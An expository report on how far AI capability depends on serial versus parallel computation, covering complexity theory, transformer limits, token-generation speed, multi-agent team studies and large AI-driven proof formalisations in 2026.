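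Training can be limited by the wait for results rather than by computation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, credits reinforcement learning with recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A scientist may need a year to learn whether the choice was good, and a model learning from the outcome would have to wait just as long.

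### The hardware lottery

The evidence so far comes from methods that people chose because they ran well on GPUs. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Ideas that don't suit the available machines look like failures. Specialised chips strengthen this effect because they make it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path".

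By this argument, AI may look parallelisable because researchers dropped the methods that were not. Transformers replaced recurrent networks, for example, at least partly because recurrent networks were slow to train on GPUs. Nobody knows how good recurrent networks would be today with as much money and effort behind them. A survey of today's AI systems therefore can't show that intelligence is parallel by nature.

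*Beyond Moore's Law* similarly warns that transformers could crowd out alternatives such as text diffusion, a method that starts from garbled text and corrects all of it over several rounds. Text diffusion is itself highly parallel, so the lottery isn't only a matter of parallel methods beating serial ones. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence the hardware, because writing algorithms for machines that are not yet common gives manufacturers a reason to build them. NVIDIA's matrix units fit this account, since the company added them after neural networks had become an important source of demand for its chips. Researchers may persuade a chip maker to add another kind of parallel unit, but limits on voltage and heat rule out a processor with a 100 GHz clock.

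The objection is strong against the general claim that intelligence is largely parallelisable, but it has little force against the narrower claim that at least one parallel method leads to general AI. The narrower claim depends on what the surviving methods can do, however many serial methods researchers overlooked.

### What these systems can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this with time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. It then fits a curve that gives an AI system's chance of success for each length of task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. Task length is the time people need, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

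In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, from later that year, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially. In METR's original plot, the horizon had doubled about every four months.

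The measure is especially relevant here because it does not treat easily divided work as one long task. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals the next fault. Models trained on many chips in parallel can therefore do work that people have to do largely in order.

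The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an eight-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 18 hours. Equal multiples of the horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

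A horizon of eight hours also does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a day. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the material, as a freelancer would be. METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. When it asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

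## Which parts of reasoning have to be done in order?

Some reasoning seems to need many steps in a fixed order, because each step uses the result of the one before and nobody knows a shortcut. Language models do this work by writing a chain of thought, the intermediate text before an answer, so their writing speed limits how soon they finish. Most computer scientists believe some of this work has no fast parallel method, but nobody has proved it.

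### Calculations with and without a shortcut

A calculation can look serial even when it has a shortcut. Suppose the rule "double the number, add one and keep the last six digits" is applied a million times, with each result feeding the next. The direct method needs a million steps in order. But applying the rule twice is the same as multiplying by 4 and adding 3, and applying that new rule twice is the same as multiplying by 16 and adding 15, still keeping only the last six digits. Each round doubles the number of applications that one rule covers, so about 20 rounds are enough.

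Repeated squaring, the earlier example of serial work, also has a shortcut. Squaring a number a million times raises it to the power 2^1,000,000. The last hundred digits of a number's powers eventually repeat in a cycle of known length, so a mathematician who needs only those digits can replace the exponent with one of about a hundred digits. The calculation then takes roughly 700 multiplications in a row instead of a million.

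For other rules, nobody has found a shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, which acts on a row of cells that are either on or off. At each step, an off cell turns on if its right-hand neighbour is on, an on cell turns off if both its neighbours are on, and every other cell stays as it is.

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | □□□□□□□■ |
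| 1 | □□□□□□■■ |
| 2 | □□□□□■■■ |
| 3 | □□□□■■□■ |
| 4 | □□□■■■■■ |
| 5 | □□■■□□□■ |
| 6 | □■■■□□■■ |

With one processor per cell, a machine can update a whole row of Rule 110 at once, but it has to work through the rows in order. Rule 110 can simulate any computer program given the right starting row, so a general shortcut for Rule 110 would speed up every program.

A big enough table makes it possible to skip some rows. A cell's state ten rows down depends on 21 cells in the current row, so a table with 2²¹ entries, about 2 million, gives the answer in one step. Skipping a hundred rows takes 2²⁰¹ entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Liu and colleagues point out a similar tradeoff in neural networks, which can often be made shallower only by making them exponentially wider.

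### P and NC

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, makes the distinction precise with two classes of yes-or-no problems. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) gives the standard definitions. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n². NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. For an input of a million items, log n is about 20 and its square is 400, so a problem in NC might take a few hundred steps where a serial method takes millions.

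Every problem in NC is also in P, because one computer can do the work of all the processors in turn. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC. Any problem in P but outside NC is inherently serial, meaning no realistic number of processors can solve it very fast.

The best candidates are the P-complete problems. If any one of them had a fast parallel method, so would every problem in P. One is the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given circuit of logic gates with given inputs. Another is like working out who will attend a party when each guest will come only if at least three friends do. One cancellation can cause others, and the host wants to know who is left at the end. Graph theorists call the remaining group a k-core. A single computer can find it quickly by repeatedly removing anyone with fewer than three friends still coming. According to *Sub-polynomial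 parameterized complexity of k-core* (2026), researchers have worked hard on parallel methods because modern networks are so large, but the general problem is P-complete.

Proving that P and NC differ would require ruling out every fast parallel method for at least one problem in P, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

### One pass through a transformer

A transformer processes all positions in a text at once, so a network with 96 layers processes any question in 96 steps, one per layer, however hard the question is.

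The class TC⁰ describes this kind of shallow computation. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially. Besides the usual logic gates, these circuits have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass through a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰.

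TC⁰ is probably much smaller than NC. Suppose someone shuffles five cups a thousand times and asks where each one ends up. Parallel processors can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds, so the problem is in NC. But the number of rounds grows with the number of shuffles, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve the problem. A problem can therefore be too deep for one pass of a transformer without being inherently serial.

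A chain of thought avoids this limit by running the network again for every token. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the model can record the order of the cups after each shuffle and continue from there. For a 96-layer model and a text of 32,768 tokens, Liu and colleagues count 96 layer steps to read the text during training and 96 × 32,768, or about 3.1 million, to write it.

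Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a transformer with a chain of t tokens can imitate a simple computer running for t steps. With chains of polynomial length, transformers can in principle solve every problem in P. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that progress on many important problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. In their formal hypothesis, they classify four kinds of problem as inherently serial: predicting systems like Rule 110, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. All four claims depend on the assumption that P and NC differ.

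The evidence for the four varies. The claim about Rule 110 and similar systems follows from known proofs of P-completeness. The claim about moving bodies rests on a 1982 design by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli for a computer made of colliding billiard balls. If balls on a table can carry out any computation, predicting where they end up must be as hard as running the program. The claim about decisions rests on a new theorem by Liu and colleagues. They build decision problems out of logic circuits and show that any rule for choosing actions that runs fast in parallel can do arbitrarily badly on some of them. These problems are artificial, so the theorem doesn't show how many real decisions are like them.

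The case that reasoning must be done in order is weakest for mathematics. A school problem about how many bottles of soda are left after a party is a small network of sums, some of which use earlier results. Liu and colleagues compare solving it to evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is P-complete in general. But many arithmetic circuits are easy to parallelise. According to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, any circuit of additions and multiplications with polynomial size and degree has an equivalent whose depth grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of inputs. The degree counts how many inputs are multiplied together, which is rarely many in school problems. Harder mathematics may well be serial, but the comparison with circuits does not show this.

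Liu and colleagues also cite experiments in which serial computation worked better than parallel. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck found that one longer chain of thought beat a majority vote among shorter ones on four mathematics benchmarks, using the same total number of tokens. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, a control network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 4,096. These results fit the hypothesis, but the experiments tested only particular methods, so a better parallel method could still exist.

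Diffusion models start from random noise and clean it up over many steps, one after another. Surprisingly, Liu and colleagues prove that if the network doing the cleaning is in TC⁰, the whole model can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with infinitely many steps. This is because a well-trained model approaches its final output quickly. If a fixed number of steps already gets close enough to give the right answer, the remaining steps add no computing power. In practice, image quality stops improving after about 300 steps, and one language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

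The theorem applies only if the model has learned its cleaning task well and the complexity of the output does not grow with the problem. A diffusion model that writes a longer chain of thought for a harder problem breaks the second condition, so the theorem does not rule out text diffusion as a way to reason.

### One long chain against many short ones

A company with many chips can let a model attempt the same question many times at once and take the most common answer. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies when this can replace a single long chain of thought. The task uses a network of points and links split into two separate halves with the same shape. The model receives the links in random order, along with a starting point and two targets, and must say which target is connected to the start. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

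In the extreme case, their theorem shows that a single chain can always solve the task if its length grows polynomially with the network. Chains of a fixed length can't, even if the model takes a majority vote over polynomially many of them, and on some networks the vote is barely better than a coin toss. The proof shows that a vote over fixed-length chains is still a computation in TC⁰, because a majority gate can count the votes. The theorem assumes that TC⁰ does not contain all of L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size.

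For chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues had to make the simplifying assumption that a model explores a network only by looking up which points are next to a given point, and that each lookup uses up part of the chain. If the two halves are simple paths of 100 points, a model that makes 49 lookups or fewer is right exactly half the time, because at least one link remains unseen at the same position in both paths. With 99 lookups, it can follow one path to the end.

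They also designed "bridge" networks, in which a short route and a long route lead from each junction to the next. A model that cannot look ahead has to guess, so its chance of always taking the short route shrinks exponentially with the number of junctions.

To test this, they trained small four-layer transformers on bridge networks that also had dead ends. Some models learned from examples of the shortest route, some from direct routes of either kind, and some from a full search that included wrong turns. On networks with five stages, a random explorer has a 1/3 × (1/4)⁴ = 1/768 chance of taking the shortest route.

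| Training examples | Chance for a random explorer | Share of chains with a valid route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 0.13% | 0% |
| Any direct route | 4.2% | 11% |
| Full search | not applicable | 100% |

If one chain in 768 succeeds and the model guesses when every chain fails, reaching 95% accuracy takes about 1,770 chains. The model trained on full searches needs only one chain, but that chain is longer.

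On three-stage networks, a model trained on direct routes found a valid route 21% of the time. After four rounds of reinforcement learning on its own successful attempts, some of which included backtracking, it succeeded 92% of the time. Its chains also became longer, although no one had asked for this.

Three open models with 32 billion weights each, including Qwen3-32B, showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they used many tokens to describe their plan. Voting over up to 64 chains helped little below that length. Once chains were long enough, adding more of them became more efficient than lengthening them further.

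The task is easy to parallelise. An algorithm can first list the points reachable from each point in one step, then combine the lists to cover two steps, then four, so ten rounds cover a path of 1,000 links. According to Liu and colleagues, a transformer that repeats its layers a number of times proportional to log n can solve problems of this depth. The experiments with bridge networks therefore show a weakness of shallow networks with short chains, and give no reason to think parallel hardware is unsuited to the task.

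### The conjectures in December 2026

| Result | What it assumes | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 and similar problems are inherently serial | P ≠ NC | Unproved, widely believed |
| Diffusion models with a TC⁰ network stay in TC⁰ | No conjecture | |
| Diffusion models cannot solve inherently serial problems | P ≠ NC | Unproved, widely believed |
| Votes over chains of fixed length fail | TC⁰ does not contain L | Unproved, widely believed |
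| Short chains are exponentially worse on bridge networks | Models explore only from point to point | A simplification, supported by experiments |

AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in 2026, so conjectures from 2025 need checking, but the status of these two does not appear to have changed. In September, the paper on k-cores still described a fast parallel method for all of P as "widely believed" to be impossible. In November, *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) listed TC⁰ as part of L, and L as part of P, without saying that either class is strictly smaller than the next. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP that same month concerns arithmetic circuits and, according to Computational Complexity, did not supply a technique for separating the traditional classes.

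There was also reason for caution that year. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a standard logic puzzle takes exponential time, with an algorithm described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). None of the theorems about serial reasoning assume that hypothesis, but many researchers had relied on it. An equally clever parallel algorithm could disprove P ≠ NC. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of serial problems would then collapse. That would be good news for general AI on parallel hardware.

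### How much order do ordinary tasks need?

Even if both conjectures are true, the theorems describe the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues note that a parallel method may handle most instances that occur in practice. In their Sudoku example, a solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, while in a hard one each square depends on others. At the party, a few cancellations usually affect only a few friends, and the long cascades that make the problem P-complete may never happen.

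The theorems show that a network with a fixed number of layers must fail as problems get larger, but they don't show at what size. A network with 96 layers may have enough depth to do a task with 20 dependent steps in a single pass.

Approximate answers can also need fewer steps. A game-playing program can shorten the chain by looking ten moves ahead and estimating the rest. This doesn't always work, because the theorem about decisions also covers rules that are only approximately optimal. How often it works on real tasks has to be tested, and Liu and colleagues call for benchmarks that vary the ratio of serial to parallel computation.

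In practice, language models already do a lot of serial work. A 96-layer model that writes 7,500 tokens runs 720,000 layer steps in order, about as many as the neural steps in an hour of human thought. At 100 tokens per second, this takes 75 seconds. The comparison is loose because a layer and a neuron do different amounts of work, but it suggests that current hardware can run chains of steps as long as those in human deliberation. If so, the need for serial steps mainly limits how fast a model can reason.

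### Why writing is slow

To write one token, a model uses every weight that takes part in the calculation, and the chip has to fetch those weights from memory each time. For a model on one GPU, this gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An NVIDIA B300 GPU can fetch about 7.8 terabytes a second, so reading the weights for each token takes 9 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 111 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token, two operations per weight, would take only 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's peak 16-bit rate. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their clock speed would make almost no difference.

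The GPU can use this idle time to serve other people, because it can apply each weight it fetches to many conversations at once. With 100 users, it writes up to 11,100 tokens per second in total, but each user still gets at most 111. At about 145 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, so adding more users slows everyone down. In practice the slowdown starts earlier, because the GPU also has to read stored results from earlier in each conversation, which grow as the text gets longer.

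Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so the hardware reads less from memory. If 30 billion weights are active per token, at one byte each, the limit for a single user rises to 260 tokens per second.

Splitting each layer over several GPUs, as in training, also helps because each GPU reads only its share of the weights, but exchanging results takes time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the shortest possible multiplication and message take 9 microseconds together. With 100 layers and two multiplications in order per layer, that suggests a delay of roughly 1.8 milliseconds per token. Eight GPUs would need about 1.1 milliseconds for reading and 1.8 for delays, which allows about 340 tokens per second. With 64 GPUs the rate is about 515, and it could not exceed 556 with any number of GPUs. This is Amdahl's law again, with the delays as the serial part.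 A faster clock would shorten the delays only slightly if most of the 9 microseconds, nearly 17,000 cycles on a B300, is spent starting operations and moving data.

### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding makes part of text generation parallel. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, as it would when reading a finished text. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own, and the small model continues drafting from there. With the right acceptance rule, the output has exactly the same probability distribution as text the large model generates alone.

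The gain depends on how often the large model accepts the draft. If it accepts each token with probability a, and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 3.4 tokens. If the small model takes 5% as long per token as the large one, a round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, so generation is 2.8 times as fast. The 70-gigabyte model on one B300 would go from 111 tokens per second to about 310. Drafting more tokens soon stops helping, because the average cannot exceed five per pass at this acceptance rate. Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias, who proposed the method at Google in 2022, measured speed-ups of two to three times.

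The method works best on predictable text, such as the end of a common phrase or a standard piece of code. When the next token depends on a calculation the small model can't do, the large model rejects the draft and has to generate text one token at a time.

Another approach is to keep the weights closer to the arithmetic units. Liu and colleagues want chip designers to build faster serial machines that move less data, and name the Cerebras CS-3 as an example. Its wafer-sized processor has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Cerebras puts the memory bandwidth at 21 petabytes per second, about 2,700 times that of a B300. A 40-gigabyte model could then generate 525,000 tokens per second by the formula for one GPU. Real systems are far slower because the layers still run one after another and data has to travel between them. OpenAI said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model running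 on Cerebras hardware, generated more than 1,000 tokens per second.

At 111 tokens per second, a chain of a million tokens takes two and a half hours. At 1,000, it takes 17 minutes.

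## Do many AI systems working at once get more done than one?

Many copies of an AI system get more done than one if the work splits into separate parts, or if there is a reliable way to pick out a good attempt from many bad ones. When each step depends on the one before, extra copies cost more to run and can make the result worse.

An AI system is easy to copy, because training produces one set of weights that any number of chips can load. A thousand copies can answer a thousand people's questions at once, but each answer is no better than one copy would give alone. For this reason, METR counts such a batch as many short tasks rather than one long task when it measures time horizons. Copies add ability only if together they solve a problem that one copy can't solve, or can't solve in time.

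### Many attempts and a checker

The simplest way to get more ability from copies is to give them all the same problem and keep an answer that passes a check. Say that one attempt succeeds with probability q and that the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt independently has a chance q = 5% of succeeding, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 99.4%. A hundred attempts run in parallel take only as long as the slowest of them, but they use a hundred times as much computing as one. When q is small, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/q attempts. That is about 3,000 for a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries, and 3 million for one it solves once in a million.

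Real attempts are not independent, because the copies have the same weights and often fail for the same reason. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts on a set of problems. It might have a 5% chance on every problem, or a 50% chance on a tenth of them and no chance on the rest because they need a method the model lacks.

| Attempts per problem | Solved, if every problem has a 5% chance | Solved, if a tenth have a 50% chance |
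|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10% |

One attempt per problem isn't enough to tell whether parallel hardware would let an AI system solve nearly all of the problems or would soon stop helping.

The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. A user who picks at random from a hundred answers is still right 5% of the time. Taking the most common answer works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and the other 60% all make the same mistake, a majority vote over 101 attempts is right only about 2% of the time.

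An imperfect checker can be almost as bad when successes are rare. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 5% of attempts are correct, 84% of the accepted answers are correct. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, that share falls to 9%, and making more attempts does not raise it. Mathematical proofs and programs with thorough tests have good checkers, but it may not be possible to check a business plan until years after someone carries it out.

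### Dividing a fixed budget among a team

Copies can also divide a task among themselves. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested when this helps. They used agents, which are AI systems that work towards a goal over many steps with tools such as web search. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, which gave 260 combinations. In "independent" teams, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In "centralised" teams, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In "decentralised" teams, the agents debated. "Hybrid" teams had a lead agent and some direct discussion between the agents.

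| Task | Success, one agent | Success, best kind of team | Relative change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

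The financial tasks divide well. One agent can read a company's official filings while another searches the news and a third looks at its operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. A typical planning task, making a stone wall, took a single agent three moves: look up the recipe, put the stone in place, and craft. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and sending messages used up effort the agents needed for planning.

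Teams of AI agents did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, across all tasks and team types. Teams tended to do worse when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, presumably because there was less room to improve. That threshold is a rough guide, since office work is an exception and the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it.

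The experiment's design limits what we can learn from it about extra hardware. Kim and colleagues gave a team roughly the same total budget as a single agent, so each member had less to work with. This is the right comparison for someone deciding how to spend a fixed sum. A company with idle chips could give every member a full budget, and might value a faster result even if it were no better, but the experiment scored only success, not speed. The teams also had at most four agents, and the budgets matched only loosely. According to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), single agents took 7.2 turns on average and centralised teams took 27.7, with no strict limit on the tokens used for each task.

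Later studies with equal budgets mostly agree that teams do no better than single agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent did as well as a team or better on questions that require linking several facts. Its explanation is that an agent passing on its work in a message can lose information but can't add any. *PACE* (2026) lists several similar results. In one, Ferreira and colleagues ran 23 models 5,500 times and found that debate often did no better than a simple majority vote with the same budget. Voting is also a parallel method, so this result counts against discussion among agents, not against running them in parallel.

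### Larger teams

A bigger experiment, described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), was more favourable to teams of agents. In it, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws at a roughly constant rate, using 27 million tokens. Agents working alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws, using 6.5 million tokens.

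The team found about three times as many flaws per token as the lone agents. But roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the directories the lone agents had to search, and within those directories the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so neither had come close to finding them all. Bug hunting suits a large team because missing a flaw in one file does not stop the team from finding flaws in others.

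The same researchers then had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game, whose parts have to fit together. The games were all bad, regardless of team size. As the teams grew, the share of code changes that made it into the shared program fell, steeply for older models. Teams of 80 agents running two of those older models proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them. Agents running some newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared files and completed most of its changes.

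*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for web applications. Token use per agent fell until teams had about eight members, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Token use doesn't measure speed, however, so a larger team may still finish sooner.

### Two very large proofs

The most impressive work by teams of AI agents in 2026 was formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected a full formalisation to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents completed one in 11 days, writing 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language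 for proofs.

In October the company Axiom Math followed with the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directing dozens of agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports that the system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

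Such proofs divide well for two reasons. Lean is an almost perfect checker, so agents can try many times and keep whatever passes. A large proof is also a network of thousands of smaller theorems, most of which depend on few others. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a formalisation of part of the classification, with 30,298 theorems and definitions. For half of them, the longest chain of earlier results they relied on had at most two links, compared with 458 for the final theorem.

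If every item took equally long and had to wait for the items it used, the work would take 459 rounds. Unlimited agents could then finish it at most 66 times as fast as one (30,298 / 459). In a test on selected theorems, Nie and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.2 times. The need for another result often emerged only halfway through a proof, and the proof then had to wait for that result. The system also paused all other work whenever an agent reconciled conflicting definitions.

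Agents can avoid waiting for each other's proofs by first agreeing on the exact statement of a theorem. One agent can then prove it while others use it in their own proofs. The Fermat team worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which kept each statement in a separate file from its proof and recorded which statements depended on which. If a statement turns out to be false, everything built on it is wasted. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early. The first attempts, before the switch to Prove2Me, failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

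Anthropic later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. The second team also had a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (auxiliary theorems) that the first team had proved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents.

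The first team wrote about 6 billion tokens, at roughly 6,300 a second, and the second wrote about a third as many, at roughly 19,000 a second. So the second, larger team finished sooner both because it wrote three times as fast and because it needed only a third as much text. Each of its 1,000 agents averaged only 19 tokens a second. Models can write several times faster than that, so the agents probably spent much of their time waiting for Lean, for other tools or for something useful to do.

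The running times don't include all the human work that went into these projects. For Fermat, people wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem, but they occasionally told the agents what to do first. People had also built Prove2Me and a large library of formal mathematics, and the agents adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. Nobody steered the run with 1,000 agents, though the team received a list of 60 statements to prove.

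Axiom's staff had a larger role. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and includes the initial plan given to the agents. The work exposed 34 notable departures from the published proof that someone had to resolve. According to Huxiu, the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon worked with the AI to repair the most serious one, which required a new theorem.

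In both cases mathematicians had already found the proof, so the agents knew roughly which pieces they needed. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, called the result extraordinary but said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. These projects are strong evidence that large teams of agents can finish a huge job when they have a plan and a checker, but weaker evidence about original research, where finding the right pieces is much of the work.

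### The parallelisation penalty

Economists have studied the same question in human research. They often assume that output grows with the number of researchers L raised to a power λ (lambda) that is usually below one:

research output ∝ L^λ

With λ = 0.5, 100 researchers produce 10 times as much as one (100^0.5 = 10), so each is a tenth as productive as a researcher working alone. This shortfall is called the parallelisation penalty, or the "stepping on toes" effect, after the economist Charles Jones's work in the 1990s. It arises because researchers duplicate one another's work, race for the same discoveries and spend time coordinating.

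| λ | Output of 100 researchers | Researchers needed for 10 times the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 times | 316 |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 27 |
| 1 | 100 times | 10 |

Estimates of λ vary widely. Samuel Kortum (1993), in *Equilibrium R&D and the Patent-R&D Ratio*, reported estimates of 0.1 to 0.6 for the exponent linking patents to research spending. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used 1 in their main calculations and 0.75 as an alternative. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumed 0.7. Kortum's range comes from data on patents, which are a poor measure of ideas, and the later figures are assumptions.

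Whether a penalty estimated from people applies to AI copies is disputed. It may be smaller for copies, because a company that hires more researchers may have to accept less able ones, while the thousandth copy of a model is as good as the first. Copies also start with the same knowledge, need no training period and can search a complete record of what the others have tried. A thousand people could not have kept up with a database like the one the Fermat agents shared.

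However, copies tend to have the same ideas. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". When a team had to make something impressive, more than half of the agents built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another. A hundred researchers who all pursue the same idea get little more done than one. A lead agent can assign different approaches, but only ones that a copy would think of.

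Copies also start with the same knowledge but have to communicate whatever each learns later. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that those all four agents had favored the wrong one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups using the best model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models 17% to 36% of the time. The gap between models suggests that the penalty for AI teams will shrink as models improve, but nobody has measured λ for AI researchers.

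The penalty makes the speed of each copy valuable. With λ = 0.5, making every researcher ten times as fast multiplies output by ten, as long as nothing else holds up the work, while achieving the same increase by adding researchers requires 100 times as many. For research, a chip that generates ten times as many tokens per second for one user may therefore be much more useful than ten chips running at the old speed.

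### Experiments that take a fixed time

Faster thinking does not shorten steps that depend on the outside world. Suppose a project takes twelve months, nine for thinking and writing and three for experiments that must follow one another. If 100 copies of an AI do the thinking ten times as fast, the thinking takes 0.9 months and the project takes 3.9, which is about three times as fast overall. If the work divided perfectly among the copies, they would do the thinking 100 times as fast, but the project would still take about 3.1 months. By Amdahl's law, the overall speed-up can never exceed four, because the experiments are serial and take three of the original twelve months.

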